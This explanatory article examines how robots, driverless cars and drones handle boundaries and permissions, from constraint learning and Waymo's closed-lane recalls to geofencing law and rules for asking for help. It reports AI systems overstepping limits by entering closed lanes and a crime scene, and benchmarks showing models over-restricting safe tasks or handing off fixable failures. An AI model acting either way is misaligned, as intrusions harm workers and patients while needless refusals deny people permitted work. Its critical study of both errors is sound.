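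ShieldVLA had a lower safety-violation score than SafeVLA in all five simulated environments. Tayal and Nambi give the average reduction as 57%, though their table yields 55% for the summed scores and 47% if each environment counts equally. The share of runs that reached the goal without any violation rose by 13 percentage points on average, to between 32% and 68%. On a simulated wheeled robot, that share was 33% when the same critic was used as an ordinary adjustable penalty, compared with 54% for ShieldVLA, so separating the two goals seems to matter. Despite its name, ShieldVLA has no shield while the robot is operating, because it uses the critic only during training.

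*SafeDojo* moves the practice into a video model that predicts what the camera would see after each movement, so the arm can make its mistakes there and no real robot has to collide with anything during training. The video model and the collision detector learned from 1,500 simulated runs for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions. With obstacles placed near the target, the arm finished without a collision in 53.25% of simulated runs, compared with 45% for SafeVLA. With obstacles placed elsewhere along the arm's path, which neither system had practised, both scored just under 50%. In a modest number of trials on a real arm, *SafeDojo* completed 76% of its attempts at five tasks, and 70% without a collision.

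*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a broader benchmark for these models, found that every model it tested broke safety rules. The models completed the task unsafely in 6% to 12% of runs and failed unsafely in another 15% to 37%. More capable models were generally safer, which suggests that many breaches come from poor perception and control, and that better models may avoid some of them without special safety training.

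That is less likely to help with permission, because the cost signals in these experiments mostly concern physical hazards. A designer could add a cost for entering a forbidden bedroom, but a model that works from camera images can't distinguish room 12 from room 14 if the doors look the same. It would need the robot's position and an up-to-date list of forbidden rooms as inputs, and a filter could then use the same list.

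*VLSA* (2025) argues for filters because training a robot to respect a boundary leaves nothing to enforce it while the robot works. In *SafeDojo*'s comparison, however, an arm with *VLSA*'s filter finished its task without a collision in only 28.5% of runs, compared with 39% for a similar model without the filter, mainly because the arm with the filter completed far fewer tasks.

### Inferring a boundary from somebody's route

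All of these methods need someone to specify what counts as a breach. Constraint inference is an attempt to work that out from behaviour instead. For example, if a person who knows the building keeps taking a longer route, the shorter one may be off limits.

Picture the ward as a grid. A nurse steering the robot by remote control takes 10 steps to go round a certain cell, although the direct route through it takes only 6. Suppose that people choose a route with a probability proportional to exp(−0.5 × steps), so that they usually prefer short routes but not always. If the cell is allowed, the probability of the detour is

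e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.12

If the cell is forbidden, the detour is the only route, and its probability is 1. Say the robot starts with a probability of 0.10 that the cell is forbidden. After one detour, Bayes' rule gives

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.12) ≈ 0.48

and after a second, independent detour

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.12²) ≈ 0.89

Two demonstrations have raised the probability from low to fairly high, but only because the model assumes that nurses mind extra steps. If the factor were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same two detours would raise it only to 0.41.

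The second detour is also weaker evidence if the nurse may have a lasting reason to go round, such as a habit of checking on a patient along the way. If there is a 10% chance of such a reason, two detours give a probability of 0.50, and further detours can't raise it above 0.53, because a nurse with that habit would go round every time anyway.

The controls can also consistently force a demonstrator to take a roundabout path. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a joystick that moves an arm only in a flat plane, although the arm can move in three dimensions. An observer might take the resulting path as evidence of a forbidden region. The paper's method uses such demonstrations as a guide to progress without restricting the robot to the movements shown. A real arm using this method finished its task in 12 seconds, ten times faster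 than one that copied the demonstrations.

If a cell lies off every useful route, the nurse would avoid it whether or not it was forbidden, so the probability stays at 0.10. Software can mistake such cells for forbidden ones. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), an algorithm learned from two simulated experts and correctly marked the water on a map as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that neither expert had visited. This error is on the cautious side, but it would close parts of the hospital to the robot for no reason.

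The robot can look for better evidence by choosing which demonstrations to watch. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, use the fact that efficient routes run along the boundary. Their method learns from the points where a demonstration touches the boundary, so it picks start and end points that should make the next demonstration touch a part that is still uncertain. For three simulated obstacles, it correctly classified at least 99.6% of the test points, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% when it picked start and end points at random. In the hospital, this would mean asking the nurse to steer between two places whose shortest route runs through the room whose status is uncertain.

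### From grids to real robots

Research on constraint inference took shape between about 2018 and 2021. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) notes that much of it dealt with hidden obstacles and forbidden regions. One approach, constrained inverse optimal control, looks for the limit that would make the demonstrated route the best of the permitted routes close to it. It needs few demonstrations but usually requires exact equations for how the robot moves. The other, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, doesn't need those equations, but the robot typically has to explore and may break the unknown rule while learning it.

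*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes software that learns from an expert's demonstrations how the robot moves, then generates nearby routes that would have earned more reward. Because the expert did not take those routes, the software treats them as probable breaches. Nobody has to drive a real robot into a forbidden area to provide examples. The researchers have so far tested the method only in simulation.

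Real robots can already learn simple limits from video. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks points on the objects in a recording and calculates how much clearance the demonstrator kept. The calculation takes a few seconds. The robot then plans its route with that clearance as a hard limit, plus a margin for errors in predicting its own movement.

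| Task on a real robot | Trials | Error in learned clearance (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot drives round an obstacle | 5 | 2.1 |
| Arm carries a cup past an obstacle | 5 | 4.5 |
| Rope passes an obstacle | 6 | 2.9 |
| Arm pours from a cup | 5 | 2.0 |
| Arm places a hammer on a shelf | 5 | 0.4 |

The robots respected the learned limits and reached their goals in all 26 trials. This is a good start, but that result would be unsurprising even if the true failure rate were 10%. In 1,000 simulated drives, the method avoided the obstacle every time. A competing method trained on the same demonstrations learned only what the demonstrator seemed to prefer, with no hard limit, and avoided the obstacle in 7% of drives. Because both methods saw the same demonstrations, the hard limit probably accounts for much of the difference.

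Accuracy depends on the camera. With random errors of 1 centimetre in the tracked points, the learned clearance was off by about 1.5 centimetres, and with errors of 10 centimetres it was off by about 12. The limits also take simple forms, such as a distance from the centre of an object or a maximum tilt, which suit a circle around an obstacle but make an L-shaped ward hard to describe. But an engineer can check and correct the result because it is a number in centimetres, whereas SafeVLA's limits are encoded in the weights of a neural network.

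A boundary learned from one robot may not suit another. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains that software learning from demonstrations may recover the set of states from which the demonstrating robot could no longer avoid the forbidden region, which is larger than the region itself. A heavy linen trolley has to turn away from a doorway earlier than a small courier robot does, so it might turn too late if it learned the boundary from the courier. A courier that learned from the trolley would keep needlessly far away.

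Permissions are harder to learn from demonstrations than obstacles are, because the demonstrator's permissions may differ from the robot's. A wall stops both nurses and robots, but nurses can enter bedrooms that the robot may not. A robot trained on nurses' movements would learn to treat every bedroom as open to it. The hospital would have to record people steering the robot under the robot's rules. For a rule such as "enter only if a nurse has admitted you", it would need recordings both with and without a nurse at the door.

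## What happens when the boundary moves or the map is wrong?

A robot or drone works from a stored copy of its boundary, whether a surveyor plotted the boundary or a nurse taught it to the robot. A road crew may then close a lane, a hospital may isolate a ward or an authority may create a flight zone, but the stored copy won't change until somebody corrects it.

A map correction can be slow to reach a robot because it passes through several steps. Suppose a hospital isolates a ward at 10 a.m., a clerk updates the central map at noon, and the robot downloads the new map when it docks at 6 p.m. The robot's map is wrong for eight hours, even though the central map is right for the last six. Anyone investigating a breach from that afternoon would need to know which version of the map the robot had.

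An expiry date on zone data limits the problem. For example, the inspection drone could be programmed not to take off if its data are more than a day old. But that doesn't help with a zone created an hour after the download, and it grounds the drone whenever the data server fails, even if no zone has changed.

The other remedies are to send the machine updates, have it recognize signs, cones and people itself, and let officials order it to leave.

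### Pushed updates

A remote update can shrink a whole fleet's authorized operating area within a day. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi detified floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going, although the water was too deep to cross. The same day, Waymo changed the maps and weather limits for all 3,791 affected cars to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood, according to its filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall didn't require anyone to bring the cars in, because Waymo owns them and can change their software and maps remotely. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report on 6 May.

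An update covers only the changes its author thought to include. Waymo's restriction applied to faster roads, so it may not have covered the San Francisco streets where several Waymo cars got stuck in floodwater in November. An update also needs a working connection, so a hospital robot in a basement may not receive it.

As with spoken instructions, a cautious design would apply closures immediately but ask for a second confirmation before reopening an area.

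### Signs, cones and people

A machine that can recognize a closure on the spot doesn't have to wait for a map update. But Fox News points out that when the map no longer matches the road, a driverless car has to work out what counts as a lane, a barrier or a sign. Cones are difficult because the gaps between them can be wide enough for a car, and a simple obstacle detector would classify those gaps as free road. The software has to treat the separate cones as one line and give that line enough weight relative to the other things the car is trying to avoid.

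### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In six incidents on 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The closures were planned, so in principle the cars' maps could have included them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures.

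On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars. NHTSA received the first version of the report on 17 June.

Waymo said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. A car that fails to recognize the zone needs better perception, while one that recognizes it but enters anyway to avoid something else has its limits in the wrong order. The inspection drone faces the same ordering problem when a fence and a crane leave it no allowed command. Waymo didn't say how many cars had each fault, so outsiders can't tell which was more common.

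The remedy addressed both. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them a more appropriate priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and made its remote assistants better able to help a car that enters one. It began installing the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the resumption in late July, perhaps because public rides restarted later.

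The June software didn't stop the cars from entering closed lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, or 11 in 40 days, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Without the number of freeway miles driven, it is impossible to say whether the software had made these incidents rarer.

Three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter dates this to 5 November in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The broadcaster KQED reported on 17 November, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that it happened the previous week, which would fit the incidents of 9 November better.

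In a separate incident on Interstate 280, highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, using their cars to hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car appeared to try to bypass them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and footage shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down. No map could have shown this boundary because it was formed by moving patrol cars.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permits, barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had kept entering active construction zones despite the corrective measures after May. The order covers driverless testing as well as rides, but Waymo may still operate on surface streets. To get the order lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect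 and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD.

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 cars, apparently its entire driverless fleet. As of 30 November, the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

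That boundary closes every mile of freeway to protect the few miles under construction, and it makes some trips longer. It still seems reasonable for now, because Waymo's cars can reliably tell from a map whether a road is a freeway but can't reliably detect a closed lane. The order doesn't protect crews working on surface streets, although lower speeds there give a car more time to react.

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. Those figures would not include the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. The figures also don't show how often human drivers enter closed lanes. Waymo's cars may well be safer than human drivers on average and still be bad at recognizing work zones, and the extra risk falls on road workers.

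NHTSA is investigating a similar pattern with school buses. In November, it began examining whether a software update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

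### When the person giving the signal disappears

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November over how its cars behave at junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November.

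A person's signal usually still applies after the machine can no longer see it. If a nurse holds up a hand to stop the hospital robot and then steps behind a trolley, the robot should stay where it is. Its software therefore has to store the instruction, who gave it, and what would end it. If the software checks only whether someone is signalling now, it will treat a blocked view as permission to go.

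### Emergency geofencing in California

A fire crew may need a street clear before anyone has put out a cone or updated a map. During San Francisco's power outage, a Waymo car blocked firefighters despite the city's messages to driverless-car companies. The city's firefighters have filed at least 31 reports of robotaxis obstructing emergency operations since April 2025, according to the advocacy group GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). The problem extends beyond San Francisco. In July 2026, NHTSA told companies that it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders (Moon, *NHTSA Calls Out Autonomous Cars For Interfering With First Responders*, 2026).

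Since 1 July 2026, California officials, who may include dispatchers, police officers and first responders, have been able to send driverless-car companies an "emergency geofencing message" under *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (California Legislature, 2024). The message identifies an area that cars must leave or avoid and gives an initial duration, which an official can extend. The company must give its fleet that instruction within two minutes of receiving the message.

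Under California's new regulations, cars already in the restricted area must leave, no others may enter, and a company whose cars break the restriction may face permit limits or a suspension, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The company must send its direction within two minutes, but the cars may take longer to leave. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres in two minutes, so it could start a kilometre away and reach the fire before the company has to redirect it.

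An official may send the message by any commonly available means of communication and identify the place by street address, intersection or coordinates, without giving a precise boundary. This helps a dispatcher in a hurry, but an intersection is only a point, so the company has to decide how far around it the closure extends. One company might close only the intersection while another closes the four surrounding blocks. Cities and companies could agree in advance on a default radius.

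**Cars already inside.** A car in the area may have no safe way out. If a hose lies across the street, an order to leave could send the car over it or into the path of the next fire engine. The law requires each company to have a remote operator who can immobilize a car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it. An official beside the car must be able to reach that operator within 30 seconds. An instruction from a firefighter at the scene should normally override the general order to leave, because the firefighter can see the hose. The law doesn't set that priority, so companies should build it into their procedures.

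**False messages.** The geofencing provisions don't specify how a company should check who sent a message, and their definition of an official is open-ended. The best time to arrange verification is during setup. Once an official gives notice that they want to use the system, the company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information, which could include a passcode or a dedicated address. When a plausible message arrives, the company should probably redirect its cars first and verify the sender afterwards, since an unnecessary detour does little harm. It should be stricter about messages that cancel a restriction early. If a message extending a restriction is lost, the cars may return while the crew is still working.

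**Passengers.** The geofencing provisions don't mention passengers either. A car that has to avoid an area may be carrying someone who lives there. It could stop at the edge, but some passengers can't walk the last 300 metres. The problem is harder in an evacuation. If a wildfire threatens a neighbourhood, an order that keeps driverless cars out also prevents residents without cars from using them to escape. Officials could allow evacuation trips, but they and the companies would need to agree beforehand on how to express that in a message.

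There is little public information about how officials have used the power. The Fourth of July jam that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco came three days after the law took effect, but it doesn't show how well the law works, because the law defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected and a holiday celebration is planned. Even if a city had given notice on 1 July, the company would have had until mid-August to set up the system. For planned events and roadworks, cities still depend on companies to update their maps.

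A federal bill would nevertheless apply the two-minute duty nationwide. San Francisco's mayor and fire chief support it, according to The Voice's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026). The duty sounds sensible, but a national rule would be better based on records of how quickly cars have left emergencies in California.

### Flight restrictions around moving vehicles

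California's emergency geofence stays where the official puts it, but a notice the FAA issued on 16 January 2026, FDC 6/4375, created boundaries around moving vehicles. It prohibited drones within 3,000 feet horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of the Department of Homeland Security's facilities and "mobile assets", including ground vehicles and their escorts. Violators risked criminal charges, and the government could seize and destroy their drones, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026), which notes that the restriction affects people who use drones to film arrests. The project's entry doesn't give the notice's current status, so a pilot would need to check whether it is still among the FAA's active notices.

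A pilot could know the distances in advance and look up facilities with public addresses. But neither the pilot nor the drone can locate the boundary around a vehicle without knowing where the vehicle is. A distance of 3,000 feet, or 914 metres, creates a restricted circle of 2.6 square kilometres around each vehicle. The inspection drone can't fly over the restricted area because it extends 305 metres above the vehicle and the drone's ceiling is 120 metres.

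Suppose a Homeland Security car drives towards the industrial site at 15 metres per second while the drone hovers above a tank. When the car is a kilometre away, the boundary will reach the drone in less than six seconds. The drone flies at 10 metres per second, so it can't outrun the boundary. If the drone stays where it is and the car passes directly underneath, the drone will be inside the restricted area for about two minutes. Its pilot may never find out, especially if the car is unmarked.

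The remedies that work for roads are hard to apply to drones. To push updates to drones, the department would have to publish the live positions of its vehicles, which would also reveal them to the people its officers are looking for. A drone's camera is unlikely to identify a government car from 914 metres away. Officers could instead pick up the drone's Remote ID signal and warn the pilot, but they would need a quick way to make contact.

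The restriction has some justification, since a hostile pilot could use a drone to follow or endanger officers, and a fixed zone would not protect a moving convoy. But it can deter only pilots who know that a protected vehicle is nearby. California's law requires a company to act only after it receives a message with a location. If the FAA penalized only pilots who had been warned and given time to leave, or who were knowingly following the vehicles, it could still act against hostile flights without punishing the inspection drone's pilot because a car happened to drive past.

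## When permission is unclear, should the machine proceed, stop or ask?

A machine with a current map and an accurate position may still be unable to tell whether it is allowed to proceed. The hospital robot, for example, is banned from patients' rooms. On a full ward, staff may park a bed in the corridor and draw a curtain round it, and the ban is too vague to settle whether the space behind the curtain is a room. If the hospital opens a prayer room, the rules may not cover it. If a visitor beckons the robot into a bedroom after a nurse has told it to stay out, two clear instructions conflict.

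These problems need answers from different people. Only the person who gave a vague instruction knows what it meant. *CLARA* (2026) found that AI models tend to be overconfident when interpreting vague commands, and that asking clarifying questions first made the results more consistent and closer to what users wanted. The researchers have not yet tested this on robots moving around in the real world.

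When no rule covers a situation, the operator has to add one, or the next robot will have the same problem. Nobody can foresee every case. In Los Angeles, a Serve Robotics delivery robot froze in front of somebody's pet baby goat, company co-founder MJ Burk Chun told a conference, according to Fortune (2025). In a conflict over permission, the robot needs an answer from whoever has authority over the place, who may not be the person standing in front of it.

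### The police tape in Los Angeles

Another Serve robot faced a conflict of authority on 13 September 2022. Police had taped off the area around Hollywood High School after reports of a shooting, which turned out to be a hoax. A witness, William Gude, said the robot kept trying to get round the tape until a cameraman lifted it, according to Gizmodo's *Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Delivery robot goes through crime scene* describes how the robot then went through, crossed the street and passed a group of uniformed officers.

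Serve Robotics blamed a human supervisor after one of its delivery robots "plowed through" a crime scene, as Gizmodo put it. The company assigns supervisors to its robots for situations such as blockages, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Serve Robotics all apologies as delivery robot rolls through crime scene*. A spokesperson told Motherboard that the procedure was to find another route and not cross barrier tape, but "the robot supervisor believed they were being waved through".

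So two people let the robot through, the cameraman by raising the tape and the supervisor by taking that as permission. None of these reports mentions a police officer giving permission. Serve's statement is the only source for what the supervisor believed, but the video supports its account of the tape.

Asking for help more often would not have prevented this, because a person was already making the decision. The supervisor needed a rule about whose signals count. Under a simple rule, anyone could stop the robot, but only the party that set a limit, or someone it had named, could lift that limit. The hospital robot would then stay out of a bedroom if a visitor raised a hand, but would not enter just because a visitor beckoned. If a nurse had given the robot permission to enter and the patient objected, it would stay out and tell the nurse.

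Remote operators can misjudge a robot's surroundings as well as its authority. Coco Robotics, another delivery company, attributed a crash involving one of its robots to "environmental conditions and operator judgment", according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

### A rule for asking

If the robot can estimate the probability *p* that entry is forbidden, it can compare the expected losses from its three choices. Let *L* be the loss from a forbidden entry, *B* the loss from stopping when entry was allowed, and *q* the loss from asking. The expected loss is *pL* for proceeding, (1 − *p*)*B* for stopping, and *q* for asking. The table uses *L* = 100, *B* = 10 and *q* = 1.

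| *p* | Proceed | Stop | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 9.95 | 1 | Proceed |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.5 | 1 | Stop |

The robot should ask when *p* is between *q*/*L*, or 0.01, and 1 − *q*/*B*, or 0.9, because asking then has the lowest expected loss. It should proceed below that range and stop above it. The range is wide because the loss from asking is small compared with the loss from either mistake.

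A robot that couldn't ask would switch from proceeding to stopping at *p* = *B*/(*L* + *B*), or about 0.09. At that point, both choices have an expected loss of about 9.1, so asking is never the best choice if its expected loss is higher than that.

### Where the rule breaks

A poor estimate of *p* can lead the robot to proceed when it should ask. If it estimates *p* at 0.005 when the true value is 0.05, it proceeds with an expected loss of 5, compared with 1 for asking. An overconfident model makes this mistake without any sign of trouble because its estimate never reaches the threshold for asking.

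Suppose half of the robot's questions go unanswered, and it then stops. The expected loss from asking becomes 1 + 0.5 × 10(1 − *p*), and the robot should proceed whenever *p* is below 0.057 instead of 0.01. The rule therefore makes the robot proceed without asking more often at night, when fewer nurses are free, which a hospital is unlikely to want. The hospital could instead keep the threshold at 0.01 and treat silence as a refusal.

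**Many machines asking at once.** Machines wait longer for answers when many ask at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power outage. If each minute of waiting adds a loss of 1, a ten-minute queue makes asking worse than proceeding or stopping at every value of *p*. Software can shorten the queue by grouping identical questions. If six robots ask whether a ward is closed, one answer should serve them all.

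For an irreversible harm, *L* might be 10,000 instead of 100, which would lower the threshold for proceeding to 0.0001. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability was that low would take about 30,000 comparable cases without a forbidden entry, and no hospital will have that much evidence for an unusual situation. The averages also hide the fact that a delay burdens the hospital while an intrusion harms the patient. For harms like these, it is better to require positive permission before the robot enters than to rely on the calculation.

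### Setting the threshold from data

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, addresses the first of these problems, poor estimates. It uses past cases to turn a model's unreliable confidence into a threshold with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. The paper's system, KnowNo, has the model list four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and reads the probability the model gives each option.

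Suppose somebody tells the hospital robot to leave linen "at room 12". The model might give 0.65 to leaving it outside the door, 0.25 to putting it on a chair inside, and less than 0.1 to anything else. To decide whether 0.25 is high enough to matter, the developers first label the right answer in a set of sample cases. Ren and colleagues used 400. For each case, the software calculates a score:

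score = 1 − the model's probability for the right answer

A high score means that the model gave the right answer a low probability. For a success rate of 85%, the software sorts the scores and takes the 341st smallest (401 × 0.85, rounded up). If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. Two options for the linen meet that threshold, so the robot asks which one the person meant. It would have acted if only one option had met it.

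The method works because a new case that resembles the sample cases is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. Its score therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of being no higher than the 341st, in which case the robot keeps the right answer among its options. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. KnowNo also tightens the threshold slightly to allow for an unlucky set of samples.

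With a worse language model, the robot asks for help more often but doesn't fail more often. In a kitchen test with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases when it used Google's PaLM 2-L. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters, it chose the right plan just as often but asked for help in 86% of cases.

KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than simpler methods, but it still asked for help often. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, and the model had information about only some of them. The arm completed 74% of its tasks (the target was 75%), compared with 38% when it couldn't ask. It asked at 58% of its steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

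### Asking for an answer or for a hand

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it picks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. Its robot arm generates ten possible movements, and a learned model predicts the result of each. A second model describes the predicted results in words, and a third picks the ones that fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. Conformal prediction again determines which options remain. If one movement remains, the arm performs it. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and correct the movement.

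The checking model was overconfident at first. When told to reason step by step, it found so much ambiguity that it asked for clarification in nearly 100% of cases. Yuan and colleagues instead had the model list what the person might have meant before scoring the options, which let the system reach its 85% target with fewer questions. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the model has to consider that the person may be left-handed.

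When a robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins and the instructions were ambiguous, clarification raised its success rate by 15 percentage points over a version without calibration. That is only three more successes in 20 trials, so the size of the gain is uncertain. People had to intervene for 6% of the arm's time steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement between several copies of the control software triggered the request. But the researchers counted each question as a single time step, so the real difference is smaller if questions interrupt somebody's work.

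Researchers have since extended the method from robot arms to mobile robots. *CPNav* (2026) applies it to each navigation choice a robot makes while searching for an object in an unfamiliar building. Earlier systems mostly used uncertainty to decide when to give up the search.

### What the guarantee assumes

The sample cases have to resemble the cases the robot meets later. *INSIGHT* (2025), a study of when robots should request help, notes that the guarantee formally holds only if the data for tuning, calibration and testing all come from the same distribution. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) points out that robots often don't meet this condition. If the hospital collects its samples on weekdays and the robot then works on a Sunday full of visitors, the 85% figure is no longer reliable. The problem is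 especially serious when permission is unclear, because a case that the rules don't cover is unlikely to be among the samples.

KnowNo's guarantee also requires that the text given to the model describes the surrounding objects correctly and that the robot's actions succeed. Yuan and colleagues' method requires accurate written descriptions of predicted movements. The person asked must also give the right answer, which Serve's supervisor did not.

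Even when all this holds, the guarantee applies only on average across requests. If 5% of requests would take the hospital robot into a forbidden room, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet a target of 85%. A hospital could calibrate separately on requests that involve bedrooms and set a much stricter target for them than for sorting toy food. A target of 99% needs at least 99 labelled cases, and 99.99% needs at least 9,999. The method also does not use *L*, *B* or *q*, so someone still has to weigh the harm and choose the error rate.

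### Models that rarely decline

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abstain, meaning that they decline to act or ask first. They took 1,250 images from five robot datasets and wrote 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some named an object that wasn't there, some could refer to several objects, and others were impossible or contradictory, such as "Give me the red wooden block without touching it".

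Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the six main models, abstaining in 39.0% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained in 26.4%, GPT-5.4 in 12.9% and Qwen 3.5 27B in 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot actions, abstained in 16.5%. When an instruction fitted several objects, the models abstained only 2.6% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 never did in 420 cases. Its most common failure was to pick one of the possible objects and carry on. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained in 14.2% of cases with reasoning switched off and in 9.8% at the highest setting, perhaps because reasoning helped it find more ways to work around the problem.

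These figures partly reflect the models' instructions, which were to describe how they would complete the task, with no mention of declining. When Yeke and colleagues added a policy on when to abstain, with examples, the rate on a sample of 1,000 tasks rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

The test doesn't show that this fix is as easy as it looks, because every item called for abstention and a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. The benchmark also treats all guesses as equally bad. Moving the wrong one of two toy blocks may matter less than the trouble of asking, in which case the robot should just pick one under the cost rule.

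### Models that hold back too often

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested for both kinds of error. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images that show a job in progress. For a single image, the model has to choose between four responses:

- proceed
- refuse a harmful goal
- clarify, by asking for missing information
- constrain, by doing the task with stated precautions

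Sequence tasks add two more responses, which are to recover by fixing a failure itself or to escalate to a person. To score, the model must choose the right response, identify the risk and propose a workable next step. The table gives results for the single-image tasks, in percent.

| Model | Fully correct | Fully correct when it should clarify | Safe tasks restricted | Proceeded when it shouldn't |
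|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8 | 56.7 | 41.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5 | 43.8 | 47.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.1 | 1.4 | 82.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 64.7 |

The leading models seldom proceeded when they shouldn't have, but they restricted nearly half of the tasks that were safe as given. Across both kinds of task, the six closed models restricted between 26% and 75% of safe tasks. Debatable answers in the benchmark don't explain this, since three other experts labelled a sample of the safe single-image tasks without seeing the official answers, and the majority label matched the official one 96% of the time.

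Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the image sequences, getting 61.5% fully correct. It handed 22.2% of the failures it could have fixed to a person, and tried to fix 5.7% of those that needed a person. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made the opposite mistake, trying to fix 84.9% of the failures that needed a person. Qwen3.5-4B initially tried to fix 52.8% of those failures. Extra training on 40,000 examples stopped this, but raised its needless handovers from 7.1% to 55.6%.

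Yeke and colleagues found that models were too ready to act, while six months later Cui and colleagues found that the leading models were too cautious. The later study used newer models, but it also gave them a list of cautious responses to choose from. In the earlier study, a paragraph of instructions changed the abstention rate by more than 70 percentage points, so the wording may matter more than the model. A hospital can't assume that a model will ask for permission as often as the hospital needs it to. It has to test the model with the exact instructions the robot will use, on both permitted and forbidden tasks. Cui and colleagues used AI-generated images because many hazards are too dangerous to stage, so results on a real ward may differ.

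### Stated rules and unstated ones

*SafeMind* (2025) shows that models follow safety rules much more easily when the rules are stated. Its 5,558 samples include dangerous instructions, safe instructions in dangerous surroundings (such as turning on a microwave with a cat inside), steps in the wrong order, and tasks with explicit safety requirements. GPT-4o met the explicit requirements in 89.7% of cases, but it behaved safely in only 19.1% of cases with dangerous surroundings and 10.3% of cases with dangerous instructions, where it had to identify the problem itself. None of the seven models tested averaged above 40%. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

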